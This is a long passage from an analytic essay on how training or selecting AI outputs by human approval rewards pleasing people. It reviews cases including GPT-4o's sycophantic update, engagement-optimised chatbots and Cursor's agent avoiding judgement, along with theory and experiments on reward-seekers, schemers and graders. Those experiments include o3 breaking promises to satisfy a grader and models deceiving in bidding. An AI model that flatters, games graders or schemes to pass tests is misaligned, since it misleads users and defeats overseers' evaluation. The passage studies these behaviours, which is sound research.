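Both cases follow from the arithmetic of the Tab reward. When an attempt has a negative expected reward, an action that earns zero is better than trying. Cursor intended this for Tab, where the alternative was showing nothing, but not for Composer. In both cases the agent found ways to avoid being judged, rather than persuading anyone to approve bad work.

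Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. This seems right for behaviour that gets in users' way, but less convincing for persuasion, because a programmer who believes a reassuring but false description of an edit has no reason to complain. Cursor discovered even the excess of clarifying questions through its own monitoring.

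### Replies that keep people talking

Users can't test a casual conversation the way a programmer can test code by running it. Chai Research has an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues used the app's records to train reward models that predict how users will respond to a reply. At each turn, a chat model with 6 billion parameters generated several candidate replies, normally four, and a reward model picked one.

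Users' behaviour shaped the reward model, but the chat model did not learn from it, so this was a frozen proposer with a filter. The company randomly assigned users to the chat model with or without the filter, which means that any difference came from selection alone. The best filters made conversations up to 70% longer. The researchers also compared three reward models over 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
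| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The filter that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. Conversation length was therefore an unreliable guide even to the company's commercial aim. The experiment did not measure whether the conversations were good for anyone.

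Selection became stronger with more candidates, as the theory predicts. Going from four candidates to eight lengthened conversations by a further 7%, and going to 16 lengthened them by about 14%. But each doubling also doubled the computation required, and in a separate test an extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, so Chai stayed with four.

The filter also lengthened conversations with a chat model it had not been developed with. Compared with the original model's unfiltered conversations, that model's were 16% longer without the filter and 54% longer with it, a gain similar to the filter's 37% on the original model. Chai could remove the effect by switching the filter off. Irvine and colleagues left to future work a loop that would retrain both models in turn on the latest conversations.

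Meta has since built a loop of this kind for the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model. Meta released eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. The choices came mainly from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. Users had a smaller part, through models that Meta trained to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta used these predictions to help select replies for fine-tuning.

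Meta tested each release for a week against the version it would replace. Seven of the eight releases increased both how often people used the characters and how much they used them. The largest increases were 8.8% in frequency and 19.4% in amount of use. Letting the model send pictures also helped, so the gains did not all come from training on choices.

Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But people who used the characters used them 2.9% less, and the replies contained many more emojis. This looks like the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

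Version 12 was easy to catch because the mistake reduced engagement. Flattery might increase engagement, in which case it would look like progress on the same test. Between the first and last versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues regard this as an improvement, and it may be one, since preachy replies and needless refusals also became less common. However, none of the metrics they list as most significant measures whether the model agrees with users who are wrong.

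They also ran reinforcement learning twice from the same model, once with prompts from conversations with the latest version and once with prompts from conversations with older versions. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more use among people who used the characters at all. Reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in later live conversations only 50–51% of the time, about the same as chance. Results like these give a company a commercial reason to retrain on new data more often, which leaves less time to notice what the model is learning.

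### Advertisements that people click

Advertisers and Facebook users both make choices about the ads written with Meta's text-generation tool. A business writes an ad, the model suggests other wordings, and the business selects up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best with users, who choose whether to click. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on users' clicks rather than advertisers' selections.

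The researchers' data came from ads that people had written before the tool existed. Advertisers often test several texts with the same picture and audience, which gave the researchers about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text. A reward model learned to predict which ad in a pair got more clicks per view, and the researchers then used its scores to train the writing model. They did this once, and the writing model never learned from the results of its own ads.

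In a ten-week test in 2024, Meta randomly gave about 35,000 advertisers in the United States either this model or one trained to imitate a set of curated ads. The click rate was 6.7% higher with the new model, at roughly 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. Advertisers using the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, but they did not create more ads.

Jiang and colleagues take the extra versions as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. The model was not rewarded for pleasing advertisers, so any added appeal to them was a side effect of training on clicks. The extra versions also make the click result harder to interpret, because Meta's delivery system can get more clicks when it has more versions to choose from, even if the average text is no better. The main analysis does not separate this effect from that of the writing.

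The reward model identified the more successful ad in only about 57% of new pairs. As training went on, the scores it gave kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, so the researchers used a second reward model and a small number of human judgements to decide which version to keep.

Clicks are also a stand-in for what advertisers want, which is usually sales. Jiang and colleagues used them because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. They measured clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and versions created, so a misleading line that drew clicks would have counted as a success. They suggest future training could also weight clicks by how likely advertisers are to select the text. That would give the model an incentive to appeal to both advertisers and the people who see their ads, whether or not either group could tell if the text was accurate.

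### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involved ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, some of whom used it for personal advice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

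ChatGPT's users rated replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, usually without an alternative to compare. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added users' ratings as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

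As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose the main signal scores agreeing replies 0.3 points lower than candid ones, and the ratings add 0.2 points in favour of agreement. The combined reward gap is −0.1, so training still discourages agreement. If the other changes halve the main signal's influence, its contribution shrinks to −0.15 and the gap becomes +0.05. Training now encourages agreement, although neither the ratings nor the weaker main signal would have reversed the sign alone.

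OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no comparison with a model trained on everything except the ratings, which the causal test would require. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. The April update therefore seems to have strengthened an existing tendency, but how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

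The failure of the tests is better documented. OpenAI's offline tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat performance, and the results were good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company then tried the model on a small share of users, who liked it, judging by their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. This was poor evidence that the model was safe to release, because the trial relied on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, and any tendency of users to overrate agreement would skew both.

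Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also reports that this version won the trial because users came back more often.

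### What users' ratings reward

OpenAI did not publish the ratings, so its accounts cannot show how strongly users favoured the replies that were bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined this question for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations in which Claude risked leaving the user with false beliefs, made moral judgements for the user, or took over personal decisions, for instance by writing every message to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed.

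They then used the same automatic classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The study does not report that Anthropic trained Claude on these ratings, but they were concerned that a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on such ratings could learn to favour the same behaviour.

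Users gave different ratings when they had discovered a problem. Conversations with signs that a user had already acted on the model's words, such as by sending a message it had drafted, often included expressions of regret, and their share of positive ratings was well below average. But the share was above average in conversations with signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Someone who still holds the belief has no reason to mark the conversation down. Similarly, city officials rating a flawed flood plan would have no reason to mark it down until the first big storm revealed the problem.

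These comparisons don't prove that users preferred the harmful replies. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different response. People seeking reassurance might rate more generously. Subject matter is a less likely explanation because the pattern was consistent across topics.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a standard preference model, trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, favoured disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgement, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select among them by best-of-N sampling. Stronger selection neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor substantially increased it.

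The preference model therefore did not favor these replies as strongly as the raw ratings might have suggested, perhaps because its training covered more than momentary satisfaction. But it did not reliably filter them out either. By the covariance theorem for best-of-N, a flat share means that these replies were about as common among the highest-scoring candidates as among the rest. This average over 360 prompts could conceal opposite effects on different prompts, like those Shapira and colleagues found.

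## Does the proposer learn pleasing habits or a goal of being chosen?

Suppose that after years of training on officials' choices, a flood-planning model tends to reassure them with confident plans. This could be a habit that training strengthened because officials kept choosing confident plans. Or the model could have a goal of being chosen, and write confidently because it predicts that officials will pick confident plans. As long as the officials' taste stays the same, the model would write the same plans in either case.

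If the city replaces the officials with engineers who distrust confident prose, a model with the habit keeps reassuring them and isn't chosen. A model with the goal drops the reassurance and looks for another way to get chosen, which might be better calculations or errors that engineers tend to miss. Habits do most of their damage in situations that resemble the training, where people have some chance of learning to recognise them. A goal of being chosen can lead to methods that no official has seen, and a more capable model would find more of them.

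### Reward as a cause of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) gives the best-known argument for expecting habits. Turner argues that reward in reinforcement learning is a number the training algorithm uses to determine which computations to strengthen, and that people mistake it for something the trained system will try to get. In Turner's example, someone eats pizza with friends, and the brain's reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It would strengthen a thought about reward only if the person had been thinking about reward at the time. By the same reasoning, an official's choice strengthens whatever computations produced the winning plan, and these need not include any prediction of what the official would choose.

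Turner argues that selecting for reward in training need not produce systems that seek it, just as evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, if the most confident plan always wins, the officials' choices favour confident writing as much as a goal of being chosen.

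Turner also expects a system to acquire other values before it learns to care about reward. Once it understood that pursuing reward would overwrite those values, it would have a reason to avoid doing so. Turner allows that reward could still become a weaker, secondary value.

The essay covers methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly from rewards, including GRPO. But Turner had not analysed the important case where training starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about consultants, elections and performance reviews before any official judges its plans. If some of its plans already result from working out what the official wants to hear, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen that reasoning when those plans win. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still thinks ordinary reinforcement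 learning will not produce it spontaneously.

### Selection for pleasing people

Drexler argued in 2019 that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seekers, and *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) supports a similar conclusion by comparing training with evolution. Drexler points out that evolution acts on whole organisms. An organism that fails to stay alive leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else that animals do. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and nothing in that process favours a system for continuing to exist. Drexler expects the usual result to be a system that applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task and otherwise has no aims of its own.

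A footnote applies this to reward. Rewards change a system's parameters but don't add up to a total that the system tries to increase. Training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or to play at all. On this view, a proposer trained to win when a city asks for plans has no reason to seek out more cities.

Drexler does not conclude that such systems are safe. He compares them to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, and warns that similar selection could produce AI that is very good at giving people what they appear to want. This could harm people's judgement and independence even if no system had a goal, as social media feeds that maximise engagement already have. He also lists ways goal-directed behaviour could still arise, including imitation of the people in the training data, reinforcement learning and commercial pressure. These depend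 on particular conditions, so developers can do something about them.

This argument is more convincing about self-preservation than about being chosen, because training a proposer on choices rewards it for being chosen but not for continuing to exist. Although the system as a whole isn't competing to survive, the computations inside it resemble evolving organisms. Those that lead to chosen plans gain influence over later plans, and the others lose it.

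### Patterns that cause their own selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat a model as a collection of these computations, which they call cognitive patterns, and training as a process that selects among them. Each pattern affects the model's behaviour in some situations, and a pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would change that behaviour in many contexts. Their central claim is that trained models will tend to contain patterns that gained influence through the behaviour they produced during training.

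Some patterns are motivations, meaning they favour actions they predict will lead to a certain result. The term only describes behaviour and does not imply that the model feels anything. It is so broad that even closing every bracket in a program can count as a motivation, so on this definition habits and goals differ in degree.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare motivations by drawing a graph of causes and effects. Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a reward model. For a proposer that earns reward when an official picks its plan, the main chain would be:

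confident wording → official's approval → plan wins → reward → influence in later versions → long-term results

Aiming at any point on this chain can produce winning plans.

A model that has learned pleasing habits aims to give its proposals certain features, which come earlier in the causal chain than being chosen. No single habit will please every official, so a successful model would need several, such as confident wording for nervous officials and cost tables for the finance committee. Mallen and Shlegeris call this combination a kludge. With the right mix of habits, a model can be chosen as often as one with any other motivation.

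Fitness-seekers aim at the middle of the chain. A reward-seeker aims at reward, while an influence-seeker aims at influence in later versions. Both aims usually require the same behaviour. But if an experimenter offers a large reward for a blatantly dishonest plan and explains that developers will then train the dishonesty away, the reward-seeker accepts the offer and the influence-seeker declines it.

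A schemer tries to be chosen because that helps it reach a long-term goal. Suppose training somehow produced a model that aimed to have as much of the coast as possible under concrete in fifty years. It would write whatever plans people would choose today, because it has to remain in use to affect what cities build later. Mallen and Shlegeris note that people often regard schemers as the most dangerous possibility, since more power helps with almost any long-term aim.

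A model can also be motivated by a side effect of the process that gets its plans chosen. A model that sought praise in the council minutes would normally write winning plans, because an official's approval leads to both praise and victory. If it could edit the minutes, it could get the praise without winning, and training would stop favouring this motivation. How well the motivation does therefore depends on what else the model can do.

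The city presumably wants the proposer to be motivated to write the plan that would protect the city best, but that motivation is at a disadvantage whenever officials overvalue embellishment. Mallen and Shlegeris count this disadvantage against the motivation but don't treat it as decisive, because developers rarely train a model until only the most successful patterns remain. A mostly honest motivation could also survive if the proposer had a few pleasing habits that made up for the times it would otherwise lose.

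"Being chosen" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen's 2026 follow-up, distinguishes goals by how much of the model's activity they cover. If an official has to pick one of ten plans by the same model, the model is always chosen, but only one of its plans is. GRPO gives each output its own weight, so it could favour a goal of getting each plan chosen over the other nine. The essay suggests that an output would gain by sabotaging the rewards of others in its group, if it could. A flood plan might do this by disparaging rival approaches. Wanting the city to keep using the model is a different goal, and closer to influence-seeking.

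### What decides between equally successful motivations

If a habit and a goal lead to identical plans, the officials' choices can't favour either. Similarly, two equally appealing styles in a curation loop keep their relative shares however many rounds go by. Mallen and Shlegeris call the other considerations that could decide between the habit and the goal "priors", and different priors favour different answers.

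Imitation favours habits, since current models stay fairly close to the human writing they first learned from. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward. Speed also favours habits, because using a familiar phrase takes less computation than predicting an official's reaction. But simplicity may favour fitness-seeking and scheming, since a single goal can guide behaviour on every kind of task.

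Compared with a model that simply seeks reward, a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, from its long-term aim to the need to win now. That step might never affect its behaviour in training and could gradually disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks reward. However, a huge number of long-term aims would lead to scheming, which some people take as a reason to expect it.

A reader objected that such counting arguments are invalid without some claim about what neural networks tend to learn. This seems right, because there are far more ways to write a nonsensical flood plan than a sensible one, yet language models usually write sensible plans. Another reader asked about recent work on how much each prior matters, and the author knew of little.

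Mallen and Shlegeris also argue that varied training favours general motivations. When a model meets an unfamiliar task, it has no suitable habits yet, but reasoning about what will succeed can help straight away. To see how this could matter in the earlier curation loop, suppose that one plan in 1,000 comes from working out what the official will pick, and the rest come from habit. On an unfamiliar kind of brief, the worked-out plans are twice as appealing as the habitual ones. As the habits improve, this extra appeal halves every round, so the odds of a worked-out plan are multiplied by 2, then 1.5, then 1.25 and so on.

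Together, these multipliers come to only about 4.8, however long the training continues. With flood plans alone, the share of plans that come from working out what the official will pick therefore rises from 0.1% to about 0.5% and stays there. If the supplier then trains the model on hospitals, bus routes, schools and housing in turn, and the habits from one subject don't help in the next, the odds of such a plan grow by the same factor each time. After all five subjects, the share is 71%. If it had started at one in a million, it would take nine subjects to pass 50%.

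The result depends heavily on whether habits that win on one subject also win on the next. If confident wording wins as easily for hospitals as for flood defences, the later subjects give the worked-out plans no further advantage, and their share stays at 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that predicting an official's choice takes no compute and works on the first attempt. Mallen and Shlegeris themselves think that training may involve so few kinds of reward that a bundle of habits is enough.

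The order of events might matter too. If officials caught a crude exaggeration early and rejected it several times, the proposer might never try a subtler one that would have won. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model would be of little help if such accidents largely determine what a system learns.

Another reader asked what happens when a model keeps learning after release, as Cursor's do every few hours. The author suggested picking a particular moment and asking which patterns have influence then. The causal graph still applies, but there is no finished model with fixed motivations.

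### What reflection might change

In a reply to Mallen and Shlegeris, Oliver Habryka praised the model but said it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main forces shaping the motivations of powerful AI. A system that can think about its own aims may revise them for reasons that have little to do with which outputs were selected in training. Mallen later agreed that reflection might even be the dominant influence, and compared this to people, who get many of their motivations more from culture than from natural selection.

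It is hard to say which way reflection would push a proposer. Redwood Research expects goals such as reward to be unstable. A model that wants reward only on its current task has no reason to preserve that want, while a model with even a weak long-term aim has a reason to preserve that aim. A goal of getting reward also offers little guidance far from training, such as when the system completely controls its own reward. In Turner's more hopeful picture, a system that reflects will protect its existing values from being overwritten by reward, which would benefit the city if those values were about good flood defences.

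Both arguments suggest that a goal of being chosen might not last, but they differ on what would replace it. Neither essay includes an experiment. For now, the question matters more for a proposer that keeps notes between tasks and can return to its earlier conclusions than for one that writes ten plans and stops.

### How far learned dishonesty spreads

If training on choices taught only narrow habits, its effects should be limited to similar tasks. But the models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors also invented facts as sellers and nutritionists, which casts doubt on this explanation. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for dishonesty in tasks less like the training task.

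Researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play a therapist to users simulated by another language model. Some of the users were "biased", with harmful inclinations such as returning to binge drinking. Every user rated the therapist's replies, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations. They then gave it DeceptionBench, a test not specific to therapy that checks whether a model's answers contradict what it appears to believe. The original model gave deceptive answers 26.9% of the time.

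| Share of biased users in training | Deceptive answers afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

The result that Hu and colleagues emphasise, for 10% biased users, is weak. Compared with the model trained on unbiased users, which is the right baseline, the increase in deceptive answers is 2.6 percentage points. The reported percentages imply a test of roughly 180 questions, so this is about four more answers. The figure for 20% is lower than the figure for 10%. The increases at 50% and 100% are more persuasive, though the test is small for those too. On one part of a second test, which measures honesty under pressure, the score fell from about 48 to 45 when 5% of users were biased.

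The researchers found larger effects when they trained the same model on wrong answers instead of users' favourites. After training on severely mistaken medical advice, the model was deceptive 34.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% after training on sound medical advice. Most other combinations of subject and test showed a similar pattern, but training on mistaken mathematics did not reduce honesty on one test. These experiments show that training on wrong answers in one subject can make a model dishonest more broadly. They are less informative about the effects of people's choices, because nobody selected the wrong answers for being pleasing.

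Even a clear spread across subjects would not establish a goal of being chosen. Training might strengthen a general habit of telling people what they want to hear. This habit would be much broader than confident phrasing in flood plans, but it would not require any reasoning about who will choose what. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that habits stay within familiar cases than for the existence of fitness-seekers.

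### Whether models follow the judge's taste

A better test is to change what a model believes about its judge and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with models judged by a grader, an automatic process that scores outputs. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. A model with only fixed habits should write the same style of code after training on either set.

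The design depends on the conflict between two authorities. If the documents had said only that the grader liked a certain style, a helpful model might have adopted it as a style that users would probably like too.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the effect changed comparatively little during training. This suggests the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just more willing to obey whoever the documents mentioned.

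In another test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. The early version's figures are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made it keep the promise more often. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty contributed to this increase in itself.

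They also tested models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one feature of coding style, the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, and the version trained to cheat shifted 86. For Kimi K2.5, training to cheat raised the average shift only from 2 points to 15.

These results are hard to explain with fixed habits, because the documents changed the models' beliefs without rewarding any new behaviour. But the results don't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. The study's definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that satisfies the grader to achieve something else, as a schemer would. The model might even have a very general habit of finding out what the checker rewards and doing it. In practice this would be nearly as worrying as a goal, since a proposer with this habit would also change its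 methods when the city replaced its officials with engineers.

The study cannot show whether officials' choices would have the same effect as automatic graders. Graders judge enormous numbers of outputs consistently, often by rules that a model can infer. Officials disagree with one another and choose rarely, so their choices might be harder to learn to predict, and simple habits might be an easier way to get chosen.

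### Observations that would separate the candidates

The retraining test for a learned incentive can't distinguish a habit from a goal, because in either case the proposer would have learned to offer frank plans if officials had preferred them from the start. Distinguishing the two requires changing the situation after training has finished.

| Situation | Habits | Reward-seeker | Influence-seeker | Schemer |
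| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model comes to believe that officials now prefer frank plans | Confident plans continue | Switches to frank plans | Switches to frank plans | Switches to frank plans |
| A credible offer of high reward for a plan that would lead developers to remove the behaviour | Depends on the habits | Accepts | Declines | Usually declines |
| A chance to advance a long-term aim by giving up its influence in later versions | No particular response | No interest | Declines | May accept |

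Redwood Research calls experiments like the one in the second row "honest tests" because the developers tell the model the truth about its situation. It is hard to get the model to believe them. A reward-seeker might decline the offer because it expects the developers to interrupt before it receives anything. An honest model would also decline, so a refusal does little to distinguish the two. If developers respond to an acceptance by training against it, they may only teach the model to distrust the next offer, or replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker that is harder to detect.

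The model's written reasoning can help answer this question, but it is not reliable enough to settle it. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked o3 for an odd number, and o3 gave an even one after reasoning that the grader mentioned in the prompt would reward even numbers. In other cases, models recognised the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. One explained that graders would reward this, so its apparent loyalty to the user came from attention to the grader.

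That is why the researchers put the grader's preferences in documents rather than in the prompt. A supplier controls the model's weights, so it could adapt this method to officials. A city that only rents the model has to rely on prompts. Even a well-behaved proposer should adapt its plans if the city tells it that a new panel prefers frankness, so to learn anything about the model's motivation, the city would have to describe a panel whose taste conflicts with the city's own written instructions. A capable model might well notice that this was a test.

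## Can the incentive arise when choices are never used for training?

If the supplier never trains its flood-planning model on officials' choices, the model's weights stay the same, but its prompt can still change. If the city adds last year's winning plan to this year's brief, the prompt contains evidence of what officials like, and the model's new plans may follow their taste. If the model has information that it is competing, it may also infer what would win. Even if every model stays frozen, the supplier can test several and keep only the one that wins most often.

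A learned incentive has to come from training, so a model does not acquire one by adapting to its prompt. But the city could have trouble telling the difference, because a frozen model that works from a file of past winners also produces different plans when a change in the officials' taste changes the file. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, the model and the file together could count as an agent even if the model alone does not.

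### Past winners in the prompt

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, relies on this kind of feedback. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a function that scores each program the system produces. The system takes earlier programs from a database, prompts Gemini models with those programs and their scores to generate an improved version, and runs the evaluator on the result. It adds promising programs to the database, where later prompts can draw on them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the evaluator as the measure of fitness. The search doesn't update Gemini's weights, so the record of what scored well is stored only in the database.

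This feedback leads to better programs when the evaluator is hard to fool. One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the best known method. A computer can check whether such a method gives the right answer, and a persuasive description would not raise the method's score.

Some evaluators are less reliable. AlphaEvolve's users can steer the search with a language model's grades for qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. Even a numerical score may not capture what the user wants. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

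Google's Co-Scientist uses a similar loop for scientific hypotheses, which a program usually can't check. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a group of Gemini models with different instructions. Some write or review hypotheses, and another runs a tournament that compares pairs of hypotheses in simulated debates. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a score used in chess that rises with every win, and rises more if the opponent had a high rating. One model refines the leading hypotheses. Another looks for patterns in the debates and reviews, then passes its findings to the others. Later prompts can therefore contain both the winning hypotheses and the reasons they won.

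Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses had higher ratings than its earlier ones. But the ratings come from the system's own tournament, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not independent ground truth. Ratings would rise if the hypotheses got better, but also if they only gained features that the tournament's judge scores highly.

The independent checks are encouraging but limited. On 11 research goals, experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three other models. Its average rank was 2.36, the best of the four, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5. The researchers also tested eight individual drugs the system had proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, and four inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. Co-Scientist can evidently make good proposals, but experts had picked these drugs from its highly ranked candidates, so the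 tests can't show whether higher-rated hypotheses were more likely to be right.

Gottweis and colleagues found that when they gave the reviewing model search tools, the system stopped inventing hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows how badly a model judge can do without such help. The researchers had language models judge 1,920 computer programs, selected the best of every 16, and compared the verdicts with test results. When they changed one word in the instructions, judges from the Llama and Mistral families went from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. Making a judge write its own solution first reduced the excess approval if the judge could solve the problem, but backfired with the smallest judge, which couldn't.

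The flood example shows how much depends on the judge. Suppose the supplier keeps a shared file of winning plans from many cities. Each new plan has a 30% chance of copying the style of a winner picked at random from the previous round. Otherwise the model writes as it always has, embellishing 5% of the time. If *w* is the share of the previous round's winners that were embellished, the share of new plans that are embellished is

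0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × *w*.

If officials read ten plans and always prefer an embellished one, *w* is 40% after the first round. The share of embellished plans rises from 5% to 16%, then to 28%, and settles at about 33%. If the officials always preferred plain plans, the share would fall to 3.5% with the same file.

The formula is the same as for a curation loop with 70% original data, because the model's unchanged habits take the place of the original data. If embellishment only doubled a plan's odds of being picked, the share of embellished plans would settle at about 8%, even with many candidates. If the supplier deletes the file, the share returns to 5% at the next meeting, whereas a choice-trained proposer that had reached 33% would stay there.

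A model can also rewrite its own instructions after seeing which proposals won. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bid against each other for contracts. In single-round bidding, before the models had any feedback, their bids were deceptive more than 84% of the time. Telling them that deception was allowed made their bids more heavily deceptive but didn't help them win. According to a summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), models that could reflect on the results and revise their instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities in ways that won more contracts. Feedback therefore seems to have made existing deception more effective rather than introduced it.

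Information in a prompt lasts only as long as the text does. If the text appears only in a conversation, it is gone when the conversation ends. A file or a rewritten set of instructions lasts until someone deletes it, and replacing the model doesn't help if the new model reads the same file. Deleting the whole file may remove useful lessons about drainage along with those about what officials like to hear.

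### Memory of the user

Many assistants now keep notes about each user between conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to agree with a user more when they had a stored profile of that user. Models also mirrored the user's perspective more when the context revealed more about it. An official who once complained about gloomy plans might therefore get more cheerful ones for years, even though nobody trained the model on the complaint.

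This did not happen with every model. Profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was bad at building them from conversations. Information about the user did not increase it in GPT 5.1 either, although the paper notes that other ways of personalising the model might. The paper concludes that models often personalise by mirroring the user, but there are other ways to do it. A planning model could instead remember that an official distrusts sea walls and explain the case for them more carefully.

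*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, distinguishes three kinds of sycophancy. A model may accept a user's false statement, endorse an exaggerated value judgement, or confirm a memory that is not in its records. An official who wrongly recalls that the council ruled out wetlands last year could get ten plans based on that mistake.

These effects are usually specific to one person. A new official with a new account starts with an empty profile, so the model writes the plans it would have written without one. An official who already has a profile can get the same plans by deleting it, but first has to suspect that the profile is shaping the plans.

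### Telling a model that it is competing

Even without a record of past choices, a model can predict which option might win. Telling it that a council will pick a single plan could be enough to change what it writes.

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading commercial models discuss the same tasks with and without a prompt about competition. Another model rated their contributions for exaggerated claims about their own work, attacks on opponents, inflammatory language and flattery. These ratings make up the over-competition score in the table. A model also rated factuality, based on web searches.

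| Task | Over-competition, without and with the prompt | Accuracy or factuality, without and with the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding facts | 0.07 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.20 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 → 1.15 | 0.28 → 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 → 1.18 | 0.50 → 0.26 |

The competition prompt had much larger effects on the two tasks without a single right answer, which are more like flood planning. Most of the change was in exaggeration, inflammatory language and attacks, and very little was in flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 exaggerated the most.

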